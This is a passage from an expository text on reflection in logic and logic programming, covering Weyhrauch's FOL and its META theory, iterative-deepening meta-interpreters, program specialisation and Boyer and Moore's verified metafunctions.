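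One of Weyhrauch's examples, a tiny structure for arithmetic, shows how strictly FOL separates objects from the words for them. Its algorithm for "less than" covers only two facts, that 2 is less than 3 and that 5 is not less than 2. The plus sign has ordinary addition, but only the numerals "2" and "3" stand for anything. For 2 < 3, FOL answers yes. For 5 < 2, it reports the result as unknown, because nothing connects the numeral "5" with a number. For 2 + 3 < 2, it answers no, because addition produces the number 5 directly, without needing a numeral for it.

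Weyhrauch calls the link between a symbol and its algorithm a semantic attachment. In practice the algorithms are LISP programs. They cannot settle a sentence that begins with "for all", since that could take infinitely many checks. Weyhrauch considers this limit the reason we have logic.

FOL's evaluator combines attachments with rewriting, in which it replaces one side of an equation with the other. Suppose a user defines the factorial of n as 1 if n is 0, and otherwise as n times the factorial of n − 1. Rewriting alone would expand the factorial of 3 forever, because it cannot establish that 3 = 0 is false. Attachments alone would do nothing, because the user has attached no code to the factorial. Using both, the evaluator gets 6. Weyhrauch reports that the evaluator was only two to three times slower than a LISP interpreter.

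### META and the REFLECT command

FOL can hold many theories at once, each with its own language, simulation structure and set of facts. One of them, META, is a theory about theories. It has constants for formulas and proofs, predicates such as THEOREM, and functions such as mkand, which joins two formulas with "and". Some of its axioms describe what counts as a formula.

Most of META's simulation structure already existed in FOL. FOL's code includes routines for building formulas and substituting terms in them, and the theory that META describes is a data structure in memory. Weyhrauch attaches these routines and data to META's symbols. Kowalski's definition requires deriving the result of each substitution from clauses, whereas evaluating an expression in META runs the routine that FOL already uses.

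A fact in META can replace a long proof. As Harrison recounts, the logician Stanisław Leśniewski pointed out in 1929 that a formula whose only connective is "if and only if" is provable exactly when each letter occurs an even number of times. META can express half of this result, that such a formula is a theorem if each letter occurs an even number of times. FOL can then count letters instead of constructing a proof.

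To use such facts, FOL has reflection rules in both directions. In their general form, they connect a proof of w in the theory with the statement in META that this is a proof of w. In a simpler form, they connect a line w that depends on no assumptions with the statement THEOREM("w"). Weyhrauch illustrates the mechanism with a fact called ANDI:

```
ANDI   for all theorems thm1 and thm2,
       THEOREM(mkand(wffof(thm1), wffof(thm2)))
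```

A theorem in FOL is a record that also includes the reasons for accepting it, and wffof extracts its formula. ANDI therefore means that joining the formulas of two theorems with "and" gives another theorem. Suppose T1 is the theorem 1 + 1 = 2 and T2 the theorem 2 + 2 = 4. The command REFLECT ANDI T1,T2 has the following effect:

1. FOL switches to META, looks up ANDI, and finds that it needs two facts from the theory.
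2. It returns to the theory and fetches the records for T1 and T2.
3. Back in META, it creates the constants t1 and t2 and attaches the two records to them.
4. It puts these constants into ANDI, which gives THEOREM(mkand(wffof(t1), wffof(t2))).
5. The evaluator cannot compute THEOREM, which has no attachment because no algorithm decides what is a theorem. It can compute everything inside the brackets, and the result is the formula "1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4".
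6. Since META has established that this formula is a theorem, FOL applies the downward rule and adds it to the theory.

This is a roundabout way to join two theorems, since FOL has an ordinary rule for that. The point is to replace theorem proving in the theory with evaluation in the metatheory. Weyhrauch also saw here an answer to a dispute in artificial intelligence over whether to represent knowledge as statements or as procedures. ANDI is an ordinary sentence in META, but it works as a procedure when used from the theory below.

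### One equation, solved twice

Weyhrauch's longer example is the equation n + 2 = 7. Suppose FOL already has these theorems about numbers:

```
THM1   if p = q then p - m = q - m
THM2   (p + q) - m = p + (q - m)
THM3   p + 0 = p
```

The ordinary solution takes four lines:

1. The user assumes n + 2 = 7. The line depends on itself, so FOL prints (1) after it.
2. Putting n + 2, 7 and 2 for p, q and m in THM1 gives "if n + 2 = 7 then (n + 2) − 2 = 7 − 2".
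3. The evaluator simplifies this with THM2 and THM3. The left side of the second equation becomes n + (2 − 2), then n + 0, then n, and the right side becomes 5. The line now reads "if n + 2 = 7 then n = 5".
4. Lines 1 and 3 together give n = 5, which depends on line 1.

Another equation would need a similar proof. A user who expects many of them can instead switch to META, where an equation is a kind of formula, and explain once how to solve it. The explanation has three parts:

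- LINEAREQ(w, x) holds if w is an equation with a numeral on the right and, on the left, the variable x plus or minus a numeral. For a sum, the number on the right must also be greater than the one on the left.
- solve(w, x) is the numeral for the solution. For a sum, it subtracts the number on the left from the number on the right, and for a difference it adds them.
- SOLVE is the axiom that, for any fact whose formula is such an equation, the equation between x and the result of solve is a theorem.

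Comparing the two numbers in LINEAREQ guarantees a natural-number solution. The comparison is slightly too strict, because it also excludes n + 2 = 2, whose solution is 0.

Back in arithmetic, the user types REFLECT SOLVE 1, and FOL returns line 5, n = 5. The command passes line 1 up to META as data. The evaluator checks that the line has the right form, extracts the numerals 7 and 2, computes 5, and builds the formula n = 5, which the downward rule adds to the theory. The four-line proof is about numbers, while solve operates on an expression with a left side and a right side. Weyhrauch finds solve close to how people informally talk about solving equations, as something they do to symbols.

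Line 5 still ends with (1), correctly, because n is 5 only under the assumption in line 1. It is not a theorem of arithmetic. So in SOLVE, THEOREM has to mean "follows from whatever the given fact depends on", which is looser than its meaning in the simple form of the rule.

Weyhrauch thinks we could reasonably say that FOL has now learned to solve simple linear equations. But the user asserted SOLVE as an axiom, without proof. Weyhrauch compares FOL to a pupil who believes something because the teacher said it. A stricter user could tell FOL, again in META, to construct the ordinary proof for every equation. Weyhrauch prefers that FOL assert the solution immediately and construct the proof only if someone asks for it.

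The same move works one level higher, in a theory about META. Weyhrauch uses this to describe a much simplified version of Boyer and Moore's theorem prover, which chooses a form of induction based on whether a function's definition works through the first elements of lists or the remainders. Once this strategy is stated as a fact about META, a single command makes it available in the original theory. It was the only example in the paper that Weyhrauch had not yet run.

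### META applied to itself

A theory about META would normally be a separate theory, with another above it, and so on. Weyhrauch wondered how human memory could hold such a tower if each level completely described the one below. META can instead describe itself, because it describes theories in general and is itself a theory. Weyhrauch adds a constant, Meta, to META and attaches META's own data structure to it.

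With META as FOL's current context, a user can then type REFLECT ANDI ANDI ANDI, which produces the conjunction of ANDI with itself. The command uses the first ANDI as the fact to apply and only mentions the second and third, as the facts to join. FOL distinguishes these roles with the same routines it uses for an ordinary theory and its metatheory.

If a user asks META twice in a row for the largest step number in its proof, it gives two different answers. Suppose the first answer is 12. Recording that answer adds step 13, so the second answer is 13. If META keeps both answers as facts about Meta, it seems to contradict itself.

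Weyhrauch traces the problem to the usual idea of a rule of inference. Normally an inference adds a sentence to those already proved and leaves the things they describe unchanged. But META's own proof is one of the things META describes, so every inference changes the structure attached to META, and a true sentence can become false. He concludes that self-reflective systems need a new account of valid inference. FOL's code was written before this insight and could not implement it adequately.

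### Attachments that nobody checks

Every step of FOL's evaluator follows from the definitions and attachments, so its results are only as reliable as these are. Harrison's main objection is that FOL does not check them. A user can attach any code to any symbol, including code that turns 1 + 1 into 1.

A single such attachment makes the theory inconsistent, so it proves every sentence. Weyhrauch's axioms for arithmetic imply that 1 + 1 is 2, so with the attachment the theory proves that 1 equals 2. By another axiom, numbers with the same successor are equal, so 0 equals 1. This contradicts a third axiom, that 0 is not the successor of any number.

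Bad code in META could make a sound object theory unsound. If the code for mkand wrongly put "not" in front of the second formula, REFLECT ANDI would add a false sentence to arithmetic. A false axiom, such as a miswritten SOLVE, would have the same effect. Weyhrauch's justification for the downward rule explicitly assumes that the metatheory is sound, and FOL leaves it to the user to ensure this. Harrison accepts that this gap does not undermine FOL as an artificial intelligence project, but wants something better for formal verification. GETFOL, a later reimplementation of FOL, was intended to admit only acceptable proof strategies.

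### When the downward rule is safe

If the code is correct and the provability predicate describes the proof procedure exactly, the upward rule is harmless in any system with a modest amount of arithmetic. Once the system has proved P, it can verify that a particular number codes a proof of P. It therefore already proves "P is provable", and the rule only shortens the derivation.

This argument works only if the system has proved P. If a user could assume P, move up to "P is provable" and then discharge the assumption, they would get "if P, then P is provable", which is false when P is true but the system cannot prove it. FOL avoids this problem by asserting THEOREM only for a line without dependencies. The downward rule needs the same restriction, because applying it to an assumption would give "if P is provable, then P". This is the reflection schema, a much stronger principle.

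Even with this restriction, the downward rule can lead a system to conclude P when P has no proof. This happens if the system proves "P is provable" although no number codes a proof of P. Harrison explains that assuming the system is 1-consistent is enough to prevent this, since such a number then exists whenever the system proves that it does.

Under this assumption the rule adds no theorems. In any derivation that uses the rule, everything before the first use is an ordinary proof, so "P is provable" is an ordinary theorem, and by 1-consistency P has an ordinary proof. That proof can replace the first use of the rule, and repeating the process removes the remaining uses. The resulting derivation may be far longer, so the rule can still be worth having. The predicate still refers to proofs without the rule, and Löb's theorem prevents us from simply redefining it to include proofs with the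 rule as well.

For two systems, such as FOL's META and the theory below it, the 1-consistency condition applies to the metatheory. If the metatheory is 1-consistent and proves that the lower theory proves P, then the lower theory does prove P. This holds even if the lower theory is false or inconsistent, because the metatheory's proof is only about what can be derived in the lower theory.

Ordinary consistency does not guarantee that a system can prove every statement it proves to be provable. Let S be a consistent system with enough arithmetic to define its own provability. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S cannot prove that it is consistent. Adding the axiom "S is inconsistent" therefore gives a new system, T, that is still consistent. If T were inconsistent, S would refute the new axiom and so prove its own consistency.

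The new axiom states that some number codes a proof in S of a contradiction. T can verify that every proof in S is also a proof in T, so T proves that T itself proves a contradiction. This statement is false, but T remains consistent without the downward rule. Adding the rule makes T inconsistent in one step, because it lets T infer the contradiction from the statement that a contradiction is provable.

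## How a simple solver runs a more sophisticated one

A simple solver can run a definition of Demonstrate that describes a better proof procedure than its own, and it then gives the answers that the better procedure would give. Kowalski calls this bootstrapping. Like Prolog, the simple solver in this section searches depth-first and takes goals and clauses in the order they are written.

### A path that the plain solver never finds

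Suppose a graph has one edge from a to b and another from b to c. A program G describes the graph and its paths:

```
R1  Path(x, y) if Path(x, z) and Edge(z, y)
R2  Path(x, y) if Edge(x, y)
R3  Edge(a, b)
R4  Edge(b, c)
```

There is a path from a to c, but the plain solver never finds it. It uses R1 to reduce Path(a, c) to Path(a, z) and Edge(z, c), then uses R1 again on Path(a, z), and continues this way forever. Swapping R1 and R2 would solve this problem, but a programmer would have to look for such a repair in every program. Changing the proof procedure leaves the rules unchanged and works for other programs too.

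The change is to limit the number of steps and raise the limit whenever the search fails. Let Step(prog, goals, newgoals) stand for the conditions of D2 from Select to Apply, which together carry out one step of top-down solving. The modified definition is:

```
L1  Demonstrate(prog, goals, n) if Empty(goals)
L2  Demonstrate(prog, goals, s(n)) if
        Step(prog, goals, newgoals) and
        Demonstrate(prog, newgoals, n)

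L3  Search(prog, goals, n) if Demonstrate(prog, goals, n)
L4  Search(prog, goals, n) if Search(prog, goals, s(n))
```

The new argument n is the number of steps left. L2 uses up one of them, and when n is 0 only L1 can apply. L3 searches with the current limit. If that fails, the plain solver backtracks to L4, which adds 1 to the limit. The solver starts with Search, the goal Path(a, c) and a limit of 0:

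- **Limit 0.** There is a goal but no step to spend on it, so the search fails.
- **Limit 1.** R1 leaves two goals and R2 leaves the goal Edge(a, c). No steps remain for either.
- **Limit 2.** After R1, both rules for Path apply to Path(a, z), but goals remain in each case. After R2, Edge(a, c) matches neither R3 nor R4.
- **Limit 3.** Using R1, R2 and R3 leaves only Edge(b, c), one step short of a proof.
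- **Limit 4.** The solver again wastes some steps by using R1 twice in a row. It then backtracks and finds the proof:

```
Steps left   Goals                       Next
4            Path(a, c)                  R1
3            Path(a, z), Edge(z, c)      R2
2            Edge(a, z), Edge(z, c)      R3, with z = b
1            Edge(b, c)                  R4
0            none                        L1
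```

The plain solver still searches depth-first, but each simulated search must now end. G has only four clauses, so there are finitely many ways to take a given number of steps. Calls to the lower-level definitions must also end, so the solver needs the safer definition of Match.

This method, called iterative deepening, repeats a lot of work. Over the five searches the solver examines 28 lists of goals, 17 of them in the four searches that fail. The proportion examined in failed searches is much smaller when the search space grows quickly. If every list of goals led to ten others, the earlier searches would add about 11 per cent to the work of the last one. metalevel.at's *A Couple of Meta-interpreters in Prolog* tests the method on a graph with edges from a to b, from b back to a, and from b to c. Prolog runs out of memory looking for a path from a to c, while a short interpreter with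 iterative deepening finds one.

If there is no path, as from c to a, the limit rises forever. A failure at limit 4 means only that there is no proof within four steps. This makes the method risky for Prolog programs that treat failure as evidence that a condition is false. A user in the SWI-Prolog forum thread *Iterative Deepening and Cuts* wanted a program to try a condition g only if a condition q was false. With a depth limit, q can fail because the search was too shallow, and the program then wrongly tries g. Pure Horn clauses avoid this problem because a limit can delay their answers but never produces false ones.

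Some Prolog systems now offer this kind of search ready-made. *Iterative-deepening execution*, by Haemmerlé, Carro and colleagues, describes a package for the Ciao system that applies the search only to the predicates a programmer marks.

### Other ways to improve the search

Redefining Select can change the order in which the simulated procedure works on its goals. For example, Select could prefer the goal with the fewest unknowns. In the search for Harmonia's grandparents, it would then choose Parent(z, Harmonia) before Parent(u, z), whichever order the programmer had written them in, and so avoid most of the wasted checks.

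Select can also alternate between goals, so that they run as coroutines, each doing a little work before another takes over. Suppose a program sorts a list by finding a permutation w of it that is in increasing order. For ten different numbers, a sequential solver may have to build all 3,628,800 permutations, testing each one only when it is complete. With coroutines, the test for order can begin once the first two members of w are known. If they are in the wrong order, the solver rejects all 40,320 permutations that begin with them.

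Loop detection requires a record of earlier goals. *Prolog-Style Meta-Programming miniKanren*, by Amin, Byrd and Rompf, adds loop detection to an interpreter written in miniKanren, a small logic language embedded in a dialect of LISP. The paper's example is a graph that cycles from a to b to c and back to a. When queried for the nodes that can be reached from a, the plain interpreter repeats the answers b, c, a forever. With one added line, which requires that a new goal not be among the goals already tried, the interpreter gives each answer once and stops.

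Such a check can lose answers if it rejects goals that the solver needs. Suppose we add an edge from c to d to the program G and ask for a path from a to d. R1 leads to the goal Path(a, z), and using R1 again leads to Path(a, z'), where z' is a new variable. The two goals differ only in the name of the variable. If the solver abandons the second as a repetition, it can reach only b for z, because it needs the second goal to reach c. It finds no edge from b to d and wrongly concludes that there is no path. Repeated goals without variables are safer to reject, because a proof of Path(a, c) that needs to prove Path(a, c) along the way always contains a shorter proof of it.

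Intelligent backtracking avoids another kind of waste. Suppose the goals are Human(x), City(y) and Greek(x), and there are a hundred cities. If the solver first chooses Turing for x, Greek(x) fails. Ordinary backtracking then tries the other ninety-nine cities, although the city has nothing to do with the failure. Intelligent backtracking records which choice gave each variable its value, so it can go straight back to the choice of x.

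For this, the definition has to manage its own search, as in Kowalski's exercise on search branches. One of metalevel.at's interpreters keeps an explicit list of unexplored alternatives. It searches depth-first if it adds new alternatives to the front of the list. If it adds them to the end, it eventually explores every alternative and would also find the path from a to c.

These procedures don't have to exist as separate programs. A proof procedure is a method for getting from assumptions and goals to answers, and clauses that determine its answers are enough to carry it out. Kowalski writes that the definition, if consistent, can bring the better language into existence. There is then no independent procedure to test the definition against, so one has to compare it with logic itself. Every proof it reports should be valid, and if the procedure is meant to be complete, it should eventually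 find a proof of everything that follows from the assumptions. The overeager loop check reports only valid proofs, but it misses some conclusions that follow.

Programmers were using the technique before Kowalski described it. Prolog systems had used it since the first implementation, mainly for coroutines and a more convenient input notation. Kowalski also counts as an example the Prolog compiler that David Warren, Luis Pereira and Fernando Pereira wrote in Prolog in 1977.

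### A richer language on the same solver

A definition can also accept sentences that the plain solver cannot. The simplest additions are to notation, such as letting users write x + y instead of Plus(x, y). The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its chapter *Implementing Knowledge-Based Systems*, goes slightly further with this rule:

```
Can-see if Eyes-open and (Lit(l1) or Lit(l2))
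```

Horn clauses do not allow "or" among their conditions, but two more clauses in the vanilla interpreter are enough to handle it:

```
Solve(x or y) if Solve(x)
Solve(x or y) if Solve(y)
```

In these clauses "or" is a symbol inside a term, and the metalanguage still has no "or" of its own. More generally, adding clauses to an interpreter can let it prove more, while adding conditions to existing clauses, such as a fixed step limit, can make it prove less.

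"Or" in a conclusion is a bigger change. Suppose Ann is at home or at work, and that she can be reached by phone in either place. It follows that she can be reached, but a Horn clause has only one conclusion and cannot assert "Home or Work". Full clausal form allows such sentences. Each clause is a list of literals, which are atoms or negated atoms, with "or" between them. To prove that Ann can be reached, we add the denial and look for a contradiction:

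```
Home or Work
not Home or Phone
not Work or Phone
not Phone
```

Resolution combines two clauses when one contains an atom and the other contains its negation. It removes this pair and joins what is left. Here "not Phone" resolves with the second clause to give "not Home", and with the third to give "not Work". Resolving these two with the first clause leaves the empty clause.

Horn clauses can define this procedure, with lists as the names of clauses and NIL as the name of the empty one:

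```
Refute(clauses) if Member(NIL, clauses)
Refute(clauses) if
    Member(c1, clauses) and Member(c2, clauses) and
    Resolve(c1, c2, c3) and
    Refute(c3.clauses)
```

Resolve can itself be a Horn clause program. For clauses with variables, it also has to rename, match and merge literals. A depth-first solver could resolve the same two clauses forever, so a practical version needs a step limit.

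This construction answers one of Kowalski's exercises, which asks for a proof that any problem in clausal form can be expressed in Horn clauses. Let S be a finite set of clauses and S' its name. Let S* consist of the Horn clauses that define Refute, together with the denial of Refute(S'). A denial has no conclusion and counts as a Horn clause. Then S* is consistent exactly when S is, for the following reasons:

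- If S is inconsistent, resolution can derive the empty clause from it. Refute(S') therefore follows from the definition, which contradicts the denial.
- If S is consistent, resolution never produces the empty clause. Refute(S') does not follow from the definition, so adding its denial causes no contradiction.

To test whether Y follows from X, we take S to be X together with the denial of Y. The result also covers full first-order logic, because a mechanical conversion turns its sentences into clauses without affecting their consistency. Kowalski mentions that Krysia Broda wrote such a proof procedure in Prolog for the standard form of logic.

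The clauses in S* are about lists of literals, and Ann appears in them only inside names, so Horn clauses still cannot express that Ann is at home or at work. The translation also does not make hard problems easy. If S is consistent, the search for a contradiction may go on forever, as it may in the original language.

### Three meanings of "stronger"

A simulated procedure may be stronger because it searches better. The path from a to c always followed from G, and the step limit only allowed the solver to find it. A simulated procedure may also be stronger because it accepts a richer language, as Refute does. In both cases it applies sound rules to assumptions it is given, so if we accept the assumptions, we should accept the conclusions. The solver already uses G's clauses as its own assumptions, so when it derives that G proves Path(a, c), it can safely use the downward rule to conclude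 Path(a, c).

The third possibility is that the simulated system has more theorems because it has more axioms. Kowalski's family tree again gives a simple example. Let T be the family tree with the false addition that Zeus is the mother of Ares. Since mothers are female, a solver that simulates T derives

```
Demonstrate(T', atom(Female, Zeus.NIL))
```

This is true, because T proves that Zeus is female. But Zeus isn't female, and the solver has no reason to conclude that he is.

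The same logic applies to stronger mathematical theories, though it is harder to see whether their extra axioms are true. Ordinary set theory proves that arithmetic is consistent. A system of arithmetic can check this proof line by line and conclude that set theory proves the consistency of arithmetic. But by Gödel's second theorem, the system cannot prove that arithmetic is consistent, if it is consistent. So the system's ability to simulate set theory does not by itself let it prove everything set theory proves.

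A solver that accepts P because T proves it must trust T. It can express that trust by adopting T's axioms or by adding the axiom "if T proves P, then P". Either way, it gains a new assumption, for which simulating T provides no evidence. A weak system can therefore find every theorem of a stronger theory without accepting those theorems as true.

### What simulation costs

Kowalski's colleagues at Imperial College wrote several Horn clause definitions of Horn clause provability. Simple programs ran more slowly under these definitions than directly, and how much more slowly depends on the details of the definition. metalevel.at reports measurements for two versions of the vanilla interpreter, each using the two clauses for Numb to check that a million is a number. The first version took 16 inferences for each application of s and 1.95 seconds in total. The second labelled goals so that the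 interpreter could recognise them without extra tests, which reduced these figures to 11 inferences and 1.44 seconds. Prolog needs about one inference per application when it runs the clauses directly. The overhead would be larger still with ground names.

*Metacircular Interpreter (Prolog)*, from Barry's Prolog, defines a version of demo that can interpret itself, so a user can ask it to prove that it can prove a goal. Each level of interpretation multiplies the work, so if one level takes ten times as much work, two levels take about a hundred times as much.

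MetaProlog avoids the slowdown by making demo part of the system. Bowen and Weinberg explain that the machine keeps a reference to the theory it is using. A call to demo changes this reference and starts an ordinary search in the new theory, at the usual speed. But direct calls help only with procedures the machine already has, so a new procedure that exists only as a definition still has to run as a program. Bowen and Weinberg hoped programmers would eventually have a library of search strategies to choose from.

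### Specialising the interpreter

Most of an interpreter's extra work is looking up rules, taking them apart and deciding what to do with each part. This work is the same every time a given program runs, so program specialisation, also called partial evaluation, does it once in advance. A specialiser takes an interpreter and a program, carries out every step that depends only on the program, and outputs the remaining steps as a new program.

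G and its step limit again make a small example. The vanilla interpreter with a limit has three clauses, similar to metalevel.at's version:

```
Solve(Empty, n, n)
Solve(x & y, n, m) if Solve(x, n, k) and Solve(y, k, m)
Solve(x, s(n), m) if Clause(x, y) and Solve(y, n, m)
```

In each clause, the second argument of Solve is the number of steps available before solving the goal, and the third is the number left afterwards. To specialise this interpreter for G, we replace Clause in the last line by each rule of G in turn. For R1, y is then Path(x, z) & Edge(z, y) with its variables suitably renamed, and the second clause splits it into two goals. R3 and R4 have empty bodies, which the first clause solves. Writing Path(x, y, n, m) for Solve(Path(x, y), n, m), and likewise for Edge, we get:

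```
Path(x, y, s(n), m) if Path(x, z, n, k) and Edge(z, y, k, m)
Path(x, y, s(n), m) if Edge(x, y, n, m)
Edge(a, b, s(n), n)
Edge(b, c, s(n), n)
```

Solve, Clause and the symbol & have disappeared, leaving the original program with two extra arguments that count steps. The plain solver can run this program directly. With a limit of 4, it finds the path from a to c with no steps left, and with any smaller limit it fails. The specialised program therefore keeps the improved search without the overhead of interpreting the rules.

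Yoshihiko Futamura discovered in the early 1970s that specialising an interpreter for a program amounts to compiling the program. Ideally, specialising a plain self-interpreter for a program should give back the original program or something just as fast. Researchers call a specialiser that achieves this Jones-optimal. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) quotes a theorem that partial evaluation can remove all the overhead of a natural self-interpreter for a simple functional language, and adds that this has also worked in practice. The same result took longer to reach for logic programs. Leuschel, Craig and colleagues (2003), in *Specializing Interpreters using Offline Partial Deduction*, achieved it systematically for a Prolog self-interpreter, and for a debugger built on it, using a specialiser called LOGEN. The debugger added no overhead to a program when the user had not asked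 it to watch any of the program's predicates.

LOGEN relies on annotations that mark which calls to carry out in advance and which to leave for later. Leuschel, Jørgensen and colleagues tested it on 18 hand-annotated problems in *Offline Specialisation in Prolog Using a Hand-Written Compiler Generator*. The specialised programs ran 1.15 to 51 times faster than the originals, and 8.41 times faster on average. A few large gains raise that average, and a measure that gives them less weight puts the overall speedup at 2.83. An interpreter that checks temporal logic statements about how a system can develop over time ran 5.85 times faster.

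metalevel.at reports a far larger gain for an interpreter that parses sums. On a sum of ten thousand ones it took 7.010 seconds, against 0.016 for a specialised version, a factor of more than 400. But that is not a typical overhead. The interpreter made about 50 million inferences, roughly half the square of ten thousand, while the specialised program made about 70,000, or seven for each number in the sum. Specialisation had removed work that grew with the square of the input's length, so the difference would be much smaller for a short sum.

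Specialisation does not always save time. Gallagher, Hermenegildo and colleagues (2026), in *Big-step and small-step Horn clause derivations applied to operational semantics*, specialise an interpreter for a program that reverses lists. They report that the result is no more efficient than the original and is harder to read, because a specialised program keeps the behaviour of its interpreter. Their interpreter works in small steps and stores its unfinished goals, so the new program does too.

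Gallagher and colleagues wanted that behaviour so that they could convert one kind of programming-language definition into another. The rules that define a language can describe either the result of a whole computation or each step of it, and both kinds are essentially Horn clauses. For Janus, a language whose programs can also run backwards, other researchers published rules of the first kind in 2007. In 2024 a different group wrote step-by-step rules by hand and proved them equivalent. Gallagher and colleagues obtained essentially the same step-by-step rules automatically, by specialising their interpreter for the 2007 rules. They did not need a separate proof for Janus, because the equivalence follows from the correctness of the interpreter and the specialiser.

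This division of labour suits bootstrapping. *An Experiment Combining Specialization with Abstract Interpretation* (2020) recommends adding new abilities to the interpreter rather than to the specialiser, because an interpreter is often easier to change. If the specialiser is already correct, only the interpreter needs a new correctness argument. *Compiling Control as Offline Partial Deduction* (2018) applies this approach to goal selection. It presents a Prolog interpreter with a non-standard selection rule, of the kind needed for coroutines, in a form that a specialiser can compile away.

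### Interpreters that run backwards

A relational interpreter defines a relation between programs and their results. Because a relation has no fixed inputs, a solver can use it to find the result of a given program or to search for programs that produce a given result. For example, a user might write a list-joining program with a gap in it, supply a few pairs of lists and the result of joining each pair, and ask the solver to fill the gap.

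*Typed Embedding of miniKanren for Functional Conversion* (2025) describes this as turning the hard task of finding a solution into the easier one of checking it. The method can be slow because the solver may have to simulate an enormous number of candidate programs. The interpreter must be designed carefully to produce nontrivial programs in a reasonable time. According to the same paper, years of work on miniKanren have removed much of the overhead, especially when combined with specialisation.

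Ordinary specialisation requires a complete program, but the programs here have gaps. In *Multi-stage Relational Programming*, Ballantyne, Sanna and colleagues (2025) therefore compile the known parts and interpret only the gaps during the search. They tested this on interpreters for subsets of miniKanren and the functional language Racket, and found significant speedups on several program synthesis problems.

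## Adding inference rules that the system has proved correct

A solver that simulates a better procedure keeps its own rules of inference. If it first proves that the procedure accepts only theorems, it can then use the procedure as a new rule. Harrison calls this computational reflection. In FOL, a user could get a similar effect by asserting a fact such as SOLVE, whether or not it was true, but computational reflection requires the system to have a proof of the fact first.

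### From a procedure to a rule

Let DP be a procedure that takes the name of a sentence and either accepts or rejects it. Turning DP into a rule takes four steps:

1. The user defines DP in the system's own language, as a function that a machine can compute.
2. The system proves a correctness theorem: for every sentence P, if DP accepts the name of P, then P is provable.
3. To prove a particular P, the machine runs DP on its name. If DP accepts it, the system could verify that run line by line, so "DP accepts P" is a theorem.
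4. Steps 2 and 3 together give "P is provable", and the downward reflection rule gives P.

The first two steps happen only once. After that, the system can run DP and add P to its theorems without constructing a proof of P. Like the downward rule, the new rule adds no theorems if the system is 1-consistent. Its only possible benefit is to save work, and most of the dispute about computational reflection is about how much work it saves.

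### Counting instead of deriving

Leśniewski's even-number test for formulas whose only connective is "if and only if", written ≡, makes a good small example of DP. Harrison gives three kinds of axiom for these formulas, where A, B and C can be any formulas of the same sort:

```
E1   A ≡ A
E2   (A ≡ B) ≡ (B ≡ A)
E3   (A ≡ (B ≡ C)) ≡ ((A ≡ B) ≡ C)
```

The only rule of inference passes from A ≡ B and A to B. In p ≡ (q ≡ (p ≡ q)), both letters occur twice, so the formula passes the test and is a theorem. To derive it from the axioms, let F be this formula and let G be (p ≡ q) ≡ (p ≡ q):

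```
1   G                      E1
2   F ≡ G                  E3, with p, q and (p ≡ q) for A, B and C
3   (F ≡ G) ≡ (G ≡ F)      E2
4   G ≡ F                  from 3 and 2
5   F                      from 4 and 1
```

The test works because A ≡ B is false exactly when one side is true and the other false, so a longer formula is false exactly when an odd number of its letter occurrences are false. If every letter occurs an even number of times, the number of false occurrences is always even, so the formula is always true. If some letter occurs an odd number of times, the formula is false when that letter is false and all the others are true. For example, p ≡ (q ≡ p) is false when p is true and q is false.

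This argument is about truth, but the correctness theorem has to establish that a derivation exists. One can prove the theorem by induction, showing how to bring two occurrences of a letter together and cancel them. The proof describes how to construct a derivation for any suitable formula, but once the system has the proof, it doesn't need to construct the derivation.

For F the saving is trivial. A formula with a hundred letters in scrambled order still needs only a count, while a derivation has to use E2 and E3 many times to bring matching letters together, and each line may be as long as the formula.

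### A proof checker that can grow

Davis and Schwartz (1977) designed a proof checker, on paper, that could accept new rules of this kind. They wanted to use it to verify programs. Ordinary mathematical proofs contain too many small errors for this purpose, but writing out every step in one fixed formal system would take far too much work. Mathematicians avoid that work by extending their methods as they go. Once they have the laws of algebra, they calculate instead of citing a law at every step.

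The checker keeps a library of proved sentences and a list of rules. A rule R is a mechanical test on a list of sentences, of which the last is the conclusion and the others are premises. To add R, the user has to supply a proof of a justifying sentence:

```
For every list X, if R accepts X and every premise in X is a theorem,
then the conclusion of X is a theorem.
```

"Theorem" here means a sentence provable with the rules installed so far. When the checker accepts a new rule R, it rebuilds its definition of proof to include R, and the sentence justifying the next rule uses the new definition. For example, an algebra rule could accept an identity after a calculation, so that the identity takes only one step in any later proof.

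Davis and Schwartz prove by induction on the number of extensions that the checker is stable, meaning that every sentence it accepts after any number of extensions already had a proof in the original system. Suppose a new rule R accepts a list whose premises all have proofs in the original system. The original system can then prove that these premises are theorems, and by the induction hypothesis it can also prove R's justifying sentence. It therefore proves that the conclusion is a theorem.

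To get from there to an actual proof of the conclusion, Davis and Schwartz assume what they call weak ω-consistency, which amounts to 1-consistency. The system cannot prove its own 1-consistency, so their stability proof cannot be carried out inside it.

They defined the difficulty of a sentence as the length of the shortest input that makes the checker accept it, and conjectured that new rules would greatly reduce the difficulty of large classes of sentences. They had no proof, but they had two pieces of evidence. The algebra rule reduces the difficulty of an identity to one step, and certain restricted logics, called cut-free, sometimes need enormously longer proofs than the same logics with one more rule.

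### Metafunctions

Boyer and Moore (1979), in *Metafunctions*, describe a working version. They added it to their automatic theorem prover, later known as NQTHM, whose logic closely resembles LISP without side effects. The prover could use a proved equation as a rewrite rule. One such rule was the cancellation law, which reduces x + y = x + z to y = z. It applies only when the common term comes first on both sides, so it could not simplify this equation:

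```
(a + i) + (b + k) = j + (k + (i + x))
```

The terms i and k occur on both sides, but in different places. Boyer and Moore could not state a useful lemma that covered common terms at any depth, although a program for removing them is easy to describe. Their function CANCEL takes the name of an equation, lists the terms on each side, removes those the lists have in common, and builds a new equation from the rest. The result in this case is a + b = j + x.

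The correctness theorem for CANCEL is stated in terms of a function MEANING, not provability. MEANING takes the name of an expression and values for its variables, and returns the value of the expression. For example, MEANING returns 11 when given the name of x + y, with 5 for x and 6 for y. The prover has to show that CANCEL always turns the name of an expression into the name of an expression, and that the two names have the same MEANING for all values of the variables.

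For any particular equation, the prover can establish that the MEANING of its name is the equation itself. If the names of two equations have the same MEANING, the equations are equivalent, which justifies replacing one with the other. Boyer and Moore did not have to describe their logic's rules of inference inside the logic or use a downward reflection rule. MEANING covers only the functions defined before the user introduces it, so it does not cover itself and is not the definition of truth for a whole language that Tarski showed to be impossible.

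CANCEL and its auxiliary functions take up about 100 lines. One of the two authors got the prover to prove them correct in less than a day, and the proof took about eight minutes of computer time. The first attempt exposed a bug. CANCEL removed several occurrences of a term from one side of an equation when it removed only one from the other, so it would have reduced a + (a + b) = a + c to b = c. Once installed, the corrected function slowed the prover by about half a per cent on a sample of several hundred theorems, most of which did not involve arithmetic. Turning an equation into its name takes no time, because the prover already represents the equation as the data structure that CANCEL works on.

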